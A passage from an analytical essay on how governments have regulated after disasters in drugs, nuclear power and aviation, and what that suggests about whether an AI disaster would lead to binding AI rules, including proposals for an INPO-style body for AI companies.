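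He makes a similar case about 1938. The review says that the poisonings received little news coverage at first because most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's magazine, instead says that many victims were children and describes warnings in newspapers and on the radio. The accounts conflict on who died, but newspapers and radio stations could have carried warnings while giving the scandal little coverage.

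The months before July 1962 are good evidence for Carpenter's view. The birth defects were public knowledge and the bill was available, but nothing happened until someone told the story in a way that newspapers wanted to print. Yet the FDA and Kefauver had spent years collecting testimony and drafting provisions, and they couldn't get the bill through without a scandal. Peltzman, who disliked the law, doubted that Congress would have passed the efficacy rule without thalidomide. The bill probably needed both the disaster and the people who publicised it.

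The disaster created urgency, led to a unanimous vote and changed the president's mind. It also put the trial rules on the agenda in a form that nobody wanted to oppose. Nearly everything else predated the disaster. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 24 years, and in some cases it had already decided that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. Kefauver's staff had been working on the subject for three years.

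Kelsey's power to withhold approval helped the bill by giving the newspapers a heroine, but it also spared thousands of families and made the American disaster much smaller. Without that power, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale in the United States in late 1960, and Congress might have acted in response to American victims instead of a near miss.

This history strongly supports premise 1 of the countercase, that inaction before a disaster is weak evidence of what governments will do afterwards. An observer in June 1962 would have seen a stalled bill, a hostile industry and an unhelpful White House, and would have been wrong to expect the same in October. But Congress was extending a system of control that it had created in 1938. None of the bills that would let an American agency hold back frontier AI models was law in November 2026, so an AI disaster then would have been closer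 to the poisonings of 1937, which came before that system existed, than to thalidomide.

### The dispute over lost drugs

Critics of the 1962 law usually start from Peltzman's count of new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

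To find out how much of this the law caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want N\* formulas on the market, a number that grows with drug sales and spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between N\* and the existing number, N, so the number of new drugs is n = k(N\* − N). Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated that k was about two-thirds. If companies wanted 60 more formulas than existed, for example, they would introduce about 40 of them in the first year. The model predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

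His own figures give a reason for caution, because the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model, which rests on only 15 yearly observations, predicts that the number would have recovered without the law. If it would not have, the right starting point is 27, and the fall to 16.1 is about 40%.

Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain. Americans got 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Britain had its own thalidomide victims, so general alarm about new drugs cannot easily explain the difference. The law's effect was probably large, even if the model exaggerates it.

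A fall in the number of new drugs would harm patients only if some of the missing drugs would have worked, so Peltzman compared the benefits that patients lost on effective drugs with the money they saved on ineffective ones. He found that the losses were much greater, and that the law's net effect on consumers was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic article about his work, reports that he also found the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones. It adds that sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented cost a net $300–400 million a year. Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's results in *Newsweek* in 1973.

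The economists McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on the article in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), published in the same journal. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, agreed that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks, and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Outside economics, such studies had an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a Cato Institute essay.

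The tax estimate is incomplete because Peltzman's article left out the law's effects on safety, which he covered in a longer study. Critics reply that those effects may add little. The newer Cato Institute article says that no known published study shows drugs are safer than in the thalidomide era.

Defenders of the law say that counting new drugs ignores the purpose of trials. The review in Asterisk argues that the FDA's demands spread randomised trials and other methods that show doctors which drugs work. Its author concedes that the agency has often been slow and overcautious, but says that it no longer lags behind Europe and in recent years has reviewed drugs faster than any other agency in the world. This answers the complaint about slow reviews better than the complaint about cost, because companies must still pay for trials before the FDA can review a drug.

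Whether the 1962 law helped or harmed patients overall, Peltzman's figures are evidence that it was more than symbolic. It imposed costs on a powerful industry, and the economists' criticism did not get it repealed. Carpenter thinks that cancer and AIDS patients had far more influence on the FDA than the economists did, starting in the 1980s, when patients demanded faster access to experimental treatments. The FDA responded by letting some patients use unapproved drugs and accepting fewer trials in some cases, but companies still had to show that their drugs worked.

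## Three Mile Island and American nuclear regulation

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 had no detectable health effects, but it changed how the United States regulates reactors. Like the American part of the thalidomide scandal, it was closer to a near miss than a disaster, and the industry already had a federal regulator. Supporters of the regulatory response say it made reactors much safer, while critics say it ended the growth of American nuclear power.

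### A small release and a large alarm

At about 4 a.m., pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that removed heat from Unit 2, one of the station's two reactors. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam, but the control room's instruments showed the valve as shut. The operators had no gauge for the water covering the reactor's core. They wrongly concluded from a gauge elsewhere in the system that there was plenty, so they cut back the emergency supply, and the core partly melted. This account comes from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

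A relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the operators there noticed in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Their combined dose was about 2,000 person-rem. Radiation agencies commonly assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at tiny doses, with about 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem. On that assumption, the accident would eventually cause about one death, far too few for any study to detect.

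*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, describes residents as "whipsawed by conflicting information from authorities". On Thursday they heard that the danger to people off the site was over. On Friday the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, experts disagreed about whether hydrogen in the reactor might explode, before concluding that it could not. About 140,000 people left the area.

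Many Americans had also just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident. It had opened in more than 600 theatres on 16 March, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. In the film, a power company dismisses a near meltdown as a routine malfunction, and a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the film greatly exaggerated the risk, but it gave audiences a new reason to distrust a real company's reassurances. For several days nobody in authority could say how bad the accident was, and that uncertainty probably caused more alarm than the radiation dose would have if people had known it.

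### New rules from an existing regulator

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report made recommendations on the NRC, operator training, emergency planning and the public's right to information, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. A separate inquiry for the NRC reached many of the same conclusions, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page from the industry's trade group, NEI.

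After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors and did not resume until 1980. That year it also adopted an action plan for working plants as well as new ones. Owners had to improve relief valves, backup water supplies and control-room instruments, and change how they trained operators and staffed control rooms.

The accident also exposed poor planning and communication by federal, state and local governments, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*. Under a 1980 rule, a new reactor could not get a full operating licence unless the NRC found its emergency plans adequate, including plans for people within about ten miles of the plant. Owners also had to report significant events to the NRC immediately. The agency expanded a programme, authorised in 1977, that places its inspectors at plants, so that each plant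 had at least two.

These binding rules suited the accident better than the 1962 drug law suited thalidomide. Investigators could trace the meltdown to a stuck valve, misleading instruments and poorly prepared operators, and the NRC's requirements addressed all three. This supports premise 4 of the countercase, that governments will aim at the right danger, but only where investigators can find the cause. They may not find such a definite cause when an AI model misbehaves. The NRC could also make most of these changes under its existing powers, without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

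Enforcement was less impressive. In 1999 the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that owners had not made, across at least 62 plants, and another 389 that owners claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. Some of these issues predated the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a burst of new rules and stricter enforcement after 1979, followed by a backlash from a Republican Congress in the 1990s.

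### How the industry came to inspect itself

In December 1979 the utilities that owned reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. It has about 300 staff, plus about 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

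INPO sends teams, which include people who run other companies' plants, to study how a plant's staff work and give the owner a confidential report. It also collects operating data from its members and circulates the lessons. If this system had existed in 1977, the operators at Three Mile Island might have learned about the stuck valve in Ohio.

INPO cannot fine anyone or withdraw a licence, so it depends on pressure. Each year it gathers the chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter as far as the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Its ratings also affect insurance. Some members challenged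 INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

The companies accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, takes its title from that idea. Suppose 50 companies would each lose $1 billion if any one of them had an accident, and one company can spend $10 million on a precaution that lowers its chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution reduces that company's expected losses by only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. But the precaution reduces the whole industry's expected losses by $50 million, and if all 50 companies take it, each spends $10 million and cuts its own expected losses by $50 million.

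A company that stayed out of INPO would still gain $49 million from the others' precautions, so the industry needed a way to keep everyone in. Insurance gave companies one reason to stay. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and scorns the NRC, points out that the plants were in effect insuring one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that membership also had commercial benefits, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

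Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited it with the industry's present safety. Rees also judged self-regulation a success. But INPO and the NRC's new rules arrived at almost the same time, so no one can tell from the industry's later record how much either would have achieved alone.

### Whether the accident stopped nuclear power

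After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction until 2012. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

The American nuclear industry was in trouble well before the accident at Three Mile Island. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. A longer article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), had already set out the data. Utilities placed their last reactor order of the 1960–2010 period in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered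 after 1973.

Koomey and Hultman put much of the blame on slowing demand. Until the early 1970s, electricity use grew by about 7% a year, nearly doubling each decade. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth slowed to about 3% a year, which adds only a third in a decade. Utilities usually want 15–20% more capacity than their peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

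This does not clear the accident completely, because 60% of the cancellations came later. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. Interest rates peaked at around 20% at about the same time, which made any delay far more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $100 million at the start of construction and repays it with interest when the plant opens:

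| Interest rate | Repayment after 5 years | Repayment after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $161 million | $259 million |
| 20% | $249 million | $619 million |

The delay alone adds $98 million and the higher rate alone adds $88 million, but together they add $458 million. The extra $272 million comes from the combination of the two, so nobody can divide the blame exactly between the accident and the economy. The example exaggerates the effect, since rates did not stay at 20% for ten years.

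Orders had already collapsed before the accident, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse. It probably contributed to the cancellation of some half-built plants, and it may have made it harder for orders to recover. Poberejsky and Gex start from a national goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. If their estimate of lives lost depends on anything close to that number, it is much too high, because utilities were abandoning reactors years before the accident.

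Birkland's research on focusing events raises a different doubt, about whether the accident changed policy at all. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005), a student's summary of Birkland's 1998 article, reports that the accident became a rallying cry for an already powerful anti-nuclear movement but "had no real effect on policy". The first half of that claim is convincing, since Walker describes a bitter national debate throughout the 1970s, and The Nation recounts how activists had learned enough engineering to identify the faults of particular plants.

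The second half is wrong if policy includes the NRC's rules. Birkland's study concentrated on Congress, where changes made by an agency are easy to miss. His claim is more defensible if policy means the choice to use nuclear power at all, because utilities went on completing reactors in the 1980s. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, according to Physics Today. In Birkland's terms, this was single-loop learning, about how to run reactors rather than whether to run them.

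For the argument about AI, the accident is good evidence that a government will impose costly binding rules after a scare, but weak evidence that it will halt a technology. The closest the US government came to a halt was a pause in licensing, which ended in 1980 and left most existing plants running.

### Proposals to copy INPO for AI

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies build their own version of INPO. He distinguishes regulation's function of learning about new risks and how to avoid them, as INPO does, from its function of imposing binding rules and penalties. He would start with a few large companies working in the United States and hire engineers who already worry about keeping AI under control. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for evaluators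 embedded in AI companies. Victor thought this was similar to INPO but not independent enough.

The main objection is that INPO worked under a regulator that could close plants. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the problems fixed, and the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC's order. Victor largely accepts this objection. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that almost all successful self-regulation has had a government ready to step in, and he called the lack of such a threat in Washington a huge risk.

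AI companies also compete more directly than the utilities of 1979 did. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing other utilities how they ran a plant. Victor expects few AI companies to lend key employees or risk their trade secrets. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), also recommends the nuclear industry as a model. He calls AI companies hostages of one another, partly because when one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Utilities had no comparable race, and INPO's inspections were not designed to stop one.

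Victor told KPBS that nuclear power is a better guide to the risks of operating a technology than to the risks of inventing one. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, but nobody knows the equivalent for a new AI model, so peer review could spread good practice without showing that the model is safe.

A former safety lead at OpenAI has called for AI to be regulated more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of frontier models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). If this meant requiring a licence before release, the government would have a legal power that an AI industry body modelled on INPO would lack.

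The two approaches can work together, but a good record of self-regulation can also become a reason to weaken the regulator. Camacho reports that the NRC planned in 2026 to inspect power plants less, and that Nieh defended the plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. New companies were also reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. In July TerraPower, which was outside the pilot, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The companies that stayed out still needed the government's permission to run a reactor, whereas an American AI company needed no federal licence to release a model.

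## Air crashes and aviation rules

Airliners have crashed many times under the same regulatory system, so aviation offers more chances than drugs or nuclear power to see how governments respond to disasters. Governments have grounded a type of aircraft within three days of a crash. Permanent rule changes have taken much longer, in one case twelve years.

### Who investigates and who decides

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the safety rules. An agency that did both would sometimes have to blame its own rules for a crash. In *Special Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) asked for a similar separation, in which a board outside the regulator would judge the causes of accidents and publish recommendations.

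Investigators examine the wreckage, the aircraft's maintenance history and its flight recorders. The NTSB then publishes a probable cause, any contributing factors and recommendations, which the FAA may reject. If the FAA thinks a type of aircraft is dangerous, it can order airlines to inspect or repair it, or ground it at once. To make a lasting change to the general rules, the FAA normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and weigh the costs against the benefits.

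Regulators needed three attempts to get flight recorders into airliners, according to a chronology by the FAA (2022). The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then made safety rules and investigated accidents, required a simple recorder in 1941 but dropped the rule in 1944 because of wartime shortages. It cancelled a second rule in 1948, the day before the rule took effect, because no reliable device was available. The third rule, adopted in 1957, lasted and required recorders of height, speed, heading and vertical acceleration, at first only on aircraft that could fly above 25,000 feet. AI companies can record what their models do much more easily than airlines could record flights then, but investigators can count on having those records only if companies have to keep them.

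### The collisions that created the FAA

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, both aircraft had left the controlled airways, so their pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both were at 21,000 feet and expected to reach the same line at 10:31, but the rules did not require the controller to warn them. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time but could not determine why, and its report made no recommendations.

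Experts had expected an accident like this. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and civil and military aircraft still used separate control systems. FAA publications give either 65 or 80 as the number of mid-air collisions in the country from 1950 to 1955, but none involved two large airliners. Eisenhower had already appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, in February 1956 to plan a better system.

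After the Grand Canyon collision, Congress held hearings, and federal funding for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal year 1956 to $75 million in 1957. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. That August, Congress created a temporary board to modernise air traffic control and asked for a plan for the permanent agency by January 1959.

Two more collisions, both between a military jet and an airliner, shortened this timetable. One killed 49 people near Las Vegas on 21 April 1958, and the other killed 12 over Maryland on 20 May. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the Maryland collision, and 33 senators were cosponsoring it by the following day. A week after the collision, the CAB allowed officials to ban visual flying on chosen high-altitude routes, whatever the weather. Eisenhower told Congress in June that he had meant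 to send his proposal early in the next session, but the Maryland collision had made it urgent. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, 95 days after that collision.

The deadliest of the three collisions therefore led to funding and a temporary board, and the permanent agency was created in response to the two smaller ones. By 1958 Curtis had finished his plan, and collisions between civil and military aircraft showed the problem that a single agency would solve. *Air Law*, a legal commentary on the act, says that it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. But Eisenhower's original timetable suggests that Congress would have considered the agency within a year anyway, so the 1958 collisions probably changed the date of the law more than its contents.

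### Twelve years to a fuel-tank rule

TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Some witnesses thought they had seen a missile, and suspicion of terrorism dominated the investigation for more than two years, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-100*. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank had exploded. It could not establish what had ignited the vapour, but the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank. The NTSB (2022) also blamed the belief that designers could prevent explosions just by keeping sparks and other ignition sources out of fuel tanks.

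In December 1996, before it had finished its investigation, the NTSB recommended making the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA (1997) asked the public for technical comments on the recommendations but wrote that it was "not currently considering or proposing any regulatory action".

One remedy was inerting, which means adding nitrogen-enriched air to a tank until the vapour has too little oxygen to burn. Military aircraft already used it, but an industry study in the late 1990s concluded that the equipment was too heavy, unreliable and costly for airliners. The FAA first tried to improve the old approach of keeping ignition sources out of tanks. Its rule, *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review* (2001), required manufacturers to show that their tanks contained none. In 2005 the NTSB complained that tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996 and that the FAA had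 done "almost nothing" about it (Claims Journal, 2005).

By then, FAA researchers had made inerting cheaper. Military systems kept oxygen below 10% because their aircraft had to survive gunfire, but tests showed that 12% was low enough for airliners. The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and adopted it in July 2008 as *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008). Airlines had to modify about 2,700 existing aircraft. In most cases, they could not carry passengers in unmodified aircraft after 2016, twenty years after the crash.

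The FAA expected fuel-tank explosions to destroy four American airliners over 35 years if nobody took further precautions. Much of the argument over the new rule concerned how many of these explosions the 2001 measures would prevent, because only preventing the rest could count as a benefit of the rule.

| Share of explosions the 2001 measures would prevent | Explosions left over 35 years |
|---|---|
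| 25% (FAA's low estimate) | 3 |
| 50% (FAA's main estimate) | 2 |
| 75% (FAA's high estimate) | 1 |
| 90% (airlines' trade group) | 0.4 |

Using the airlines' figure instead of the FAA's main estimate reduces the number of explosions the new rule could prevent by 80%. Airbus suggested 75–90%. Airbus and the airlines' trade group said the benefits would not justify the costs and asked the FAA to withdraw the proposal.

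Nobody could measure the true percentage, because it depended on undiscovered faults. The FAA defended its estimate by listing dangers that manufacturers' reviews had missed, such as a screw that could fall into the windings of a fuel pump. In 2006 a wing tank on a Boeing 727 had exploded in India even after a modification meant to prevent sparks. A cost-benefit test for AI rules would face a harder version of this problem, because the worst AI disasters that people fear have never happened. The FAA could base its forecast on the 18 aircraft that fuel-tank explosions had damaged or destroyed since 1960.

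Some of the delay was useful, because the cheaper technology did not exist in 1996. But the delay also did harm, since a fuel tank on a Thai airliner exploded in Bangkok in 2001 and killed one person.

The 2008 rule also shows that regulators can sometimes act without a complete explanation. The NTSB never found the source of the spark, but it knew which tank had exploded, and removing oxygen protects a tank from almost any spark. An AI safeguard could similarly limit what a model can do, even if nobody knows why it misbehaves.

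### The families of Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The NTSB blamed pilot error because the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it.

The victims' families campaigned for stricter rules. According to AIN's *Colgan Air Flight 3407 Crash and Its Enduring Impact* (2025), the NTSB had long pressed Congress for better standards, and the law might never have passed without the crash and the families' lobbying. *Remembering Colgan Air Flight 3407* (2021), from the American pilots' union ALPA, adds that the crash was the fourth high-profile fatal airline accident in the US in six years.

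Despite this support, the safety provisions were stuck in a larger bill that had stalled over unrelated matters, so Congress moved them into a short extension of the FAA's authority. Without the extension, most of the agency's programmes would have shut down that Sunday, according to the Associated Press' *Congress OKs Oberstar-sponsored overhaul of airline pilot rules* (2010). President Obama signed the act on 1 August 2010, less than 18 months after the crash.

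The law's best-known provision raised the minimum experience for airline pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500, according to Frontline's *Airline Safety*. Senator Chuck Schumer had called for 1,500 hours after the NTSB announced its findings. Critics object that both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, so the rule would not have kept either from flying that night.

Supporters have a partial answer, which is that the rule would have made the captain gain more experience before he joined an airline. PBS's *FAA Misses Deadline for Implementing Pilot Fatigue and Training Rules* reports that Colgan had hired him with only 618 hours. But a pilot can fly for 1,500 hours without practising recovery from a stall. The act also required the FAA to ensure that pilots had this training, which addressed the cause of the crash more directly.

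Fatigue's role in the crash is less certain. PBS calls it a key factor, but AIN reports that two of the three NTSB board members decided it had not contributed. Congress required new fatigue rules anyway. As with the 1962 drug law, the disaster helped pass several reforms, only some of which would clearly have prevented it.

The families kept lobbying after the act passed. In October 2010 they praised members of Congress who had urged the FAA not to weaken the new law, according to the Families of Flight 3407's *Safety Management Systems*. Congress had given the FAA until August 2011 to issue the fatigue rule, but the agency did not publish it until January 2012. The Associated Press, cited by PBS, suggested that pressure from cargo and charter airlines was partly to blame. The 1,500-hour rule took effect in August 2013, according to Aero Corner's *Colgan Air Flight 3407*. Most of the public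 had probably forgotten the crash by then, but an organised group of relatives can keep up the pressure after general attention fades.

The pilots' union reported in *Colgan Air Flight 3407 10 Years Later* that only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the decade after the crash. That record is weak evidence for the 1,500-hour rule in particular, because airlines also changed their training, schedules and safety management over the same period. The count ends in 2019, before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

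### The order in which countries grounded the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the FAA knew of this danger within days, and in November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

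On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its other MAX aircraft by early the next morning as an "extra safety precaution", although it did not yet know the cause, according to Good Morning America (2019). China was the first country to ground the aircraft, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March.

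The FAA at first said it had "no basis" for grounding the 737 MAX, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with a long convention of following the FAA's judgement, and that Boeing's chief executive defended the aircraft in a call with President Trump. On 13 March Canada banned the MAX after finding that the two crashed flights had risen and fallen in similar ways. Trump announced the American grounding later that day, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019).

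The manufacturer's own government was among the last to act. Foreign regulators still had leverage, because an airliner is much less useful if other countries will not let it land. A foreign government could similarly ban an American AI model from its market, but that would not stop the developer from training or using the model at home.

Regulators could ground the MAX within days because they already had the legal power, and airlines could still fly other aircraft. Grounding also required less evidence than a permanent rule would. Regulators needed only a reasonable suspicion that the two crashes had a common cause, and could reverse the decision if they were wrong. An AI company could withdraw a model from its own servers just as quickly, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

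The first crash is harder to reconcile with the countercase. The danger was known, a reliable investigation was under way and regulators could have grounded the aircraft, yet they waited until another 157 people had died. Kingdon observed that people may dismiss one event as a fluke but see a trend in two, which fits the public reaction fairly well. The FAA did not have that excuse, because its own analysis had forecast more crashes.

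Aviation regulators who miss a warning can still learn from the next crash. Officials had several chances to find the pattern in the collisions of the 1950s and in the fuel-tank explosions. Small AI accidents could also give regulators several chances to learn, but only if they happen before an irreversible disaster, as assumed in premise 3 of the countercase.

The permanent response to the MAX crashes did not come until 27 December 2020, when Trump signed a law on how the FAA certifies aircraft. Congress passed it inside a spending bill that also contained pandemic relief, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers' employees certify designs on the agency's behalf, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft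 Certification* explains. The law kept this arrangement but required the FAA to approve those employees directly. It also required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information and gave whistleblowers more protection. The FAA had already lifted its grounding of the MAX in November 2020, before the law passed.

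## Chernobyl and Fukushima: different answers to the same accident

Unlike the American cases, the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 test whether governments act together after a disaster. Many countries protected themselves from the 737 MAX by banning it from their airspace, but a country cannot keep out fallout from a neighbour's reactor. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months, but neither put limits on reactors. After Fukushima, each government decided for itself, and Germany gave up nuclear power while most other countries that had it kept it.

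### Two treaties in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy. Western European governments put their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

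No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) explains that binding international rules had long existed for ships and aircraft because they cross borders. Governments had treated reactor safety as a domestic matter because power plants stay in one place.

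The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a UN-affiliated body that sets safety standards for civil nuclear power. It had 113 members at the time, including the Soviet Union. On 21 May its board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the treaties on 26 September, and 50 countries signed immediately.

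The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material is likely to cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause and the release. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident, but other countries decide whether to give it.

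The drafters built on earlier work. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear accidents. Its members thought a treaty would take too long to negotiate, so the agency published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the guidelines on reporting accidents, which became the basis of the notification treaty. In Kingdon's terms, Three Mile Island had already put a proposal in the policy stream when Chernobyl opened a window for it.

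The Option Space attributes the speed mostly to the IAEA. It argues that during the Cold War, neither side would readily have attended a conference called by the other, and that a new forum would have taken years to set up. That is plausible, but the IAEA also existed in 2011, when Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents. Ten days after the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's director general told its board that the emergency framework "reflects the realities of the 1980s", according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. The agency's member states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the fallout from Fukushima had gone into the Pacific, so other governments had less reason to complain.

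The treaties were also easy to sign because they required little. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the conference rejected proposals to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and to lower the threshold for reporting. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, whether or not radiation was likely to cross a border. The five nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents voluntarily if they seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

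Even the duty to give warning has a weakness, because it depends on a judgement that material may cross a border. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had delayed because it did not understand the scale of the accident or expect the contamination to leave the country. If that was true, the government could have made the same excuse under the new treaty. Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", and a clear legal duty does make silence harder to defend.

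### What the treaties left alone

Neither treaty required anyone to close, modify or inspect a reactor. Blix said "there is no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the IAEA's members. The Soviet Union modified its 14 other Chernobyl-type reactors and planned to restart undamaged units at Chernobyl within months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The last unit at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. The Soviet government also refused to discuss compensation for other countries.

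A treaty on the safety of reactors themselves took until June 1994, although the same agency handled the negotiations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to have a regulator and a legal framework for its civil nuclear plants. It contains no penalties, and its drafters called it an "incentive convention". Every three years, governments submit reports on their own plants and question one another about them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA describe improvements from this process, though both organisations have an interest in its success.

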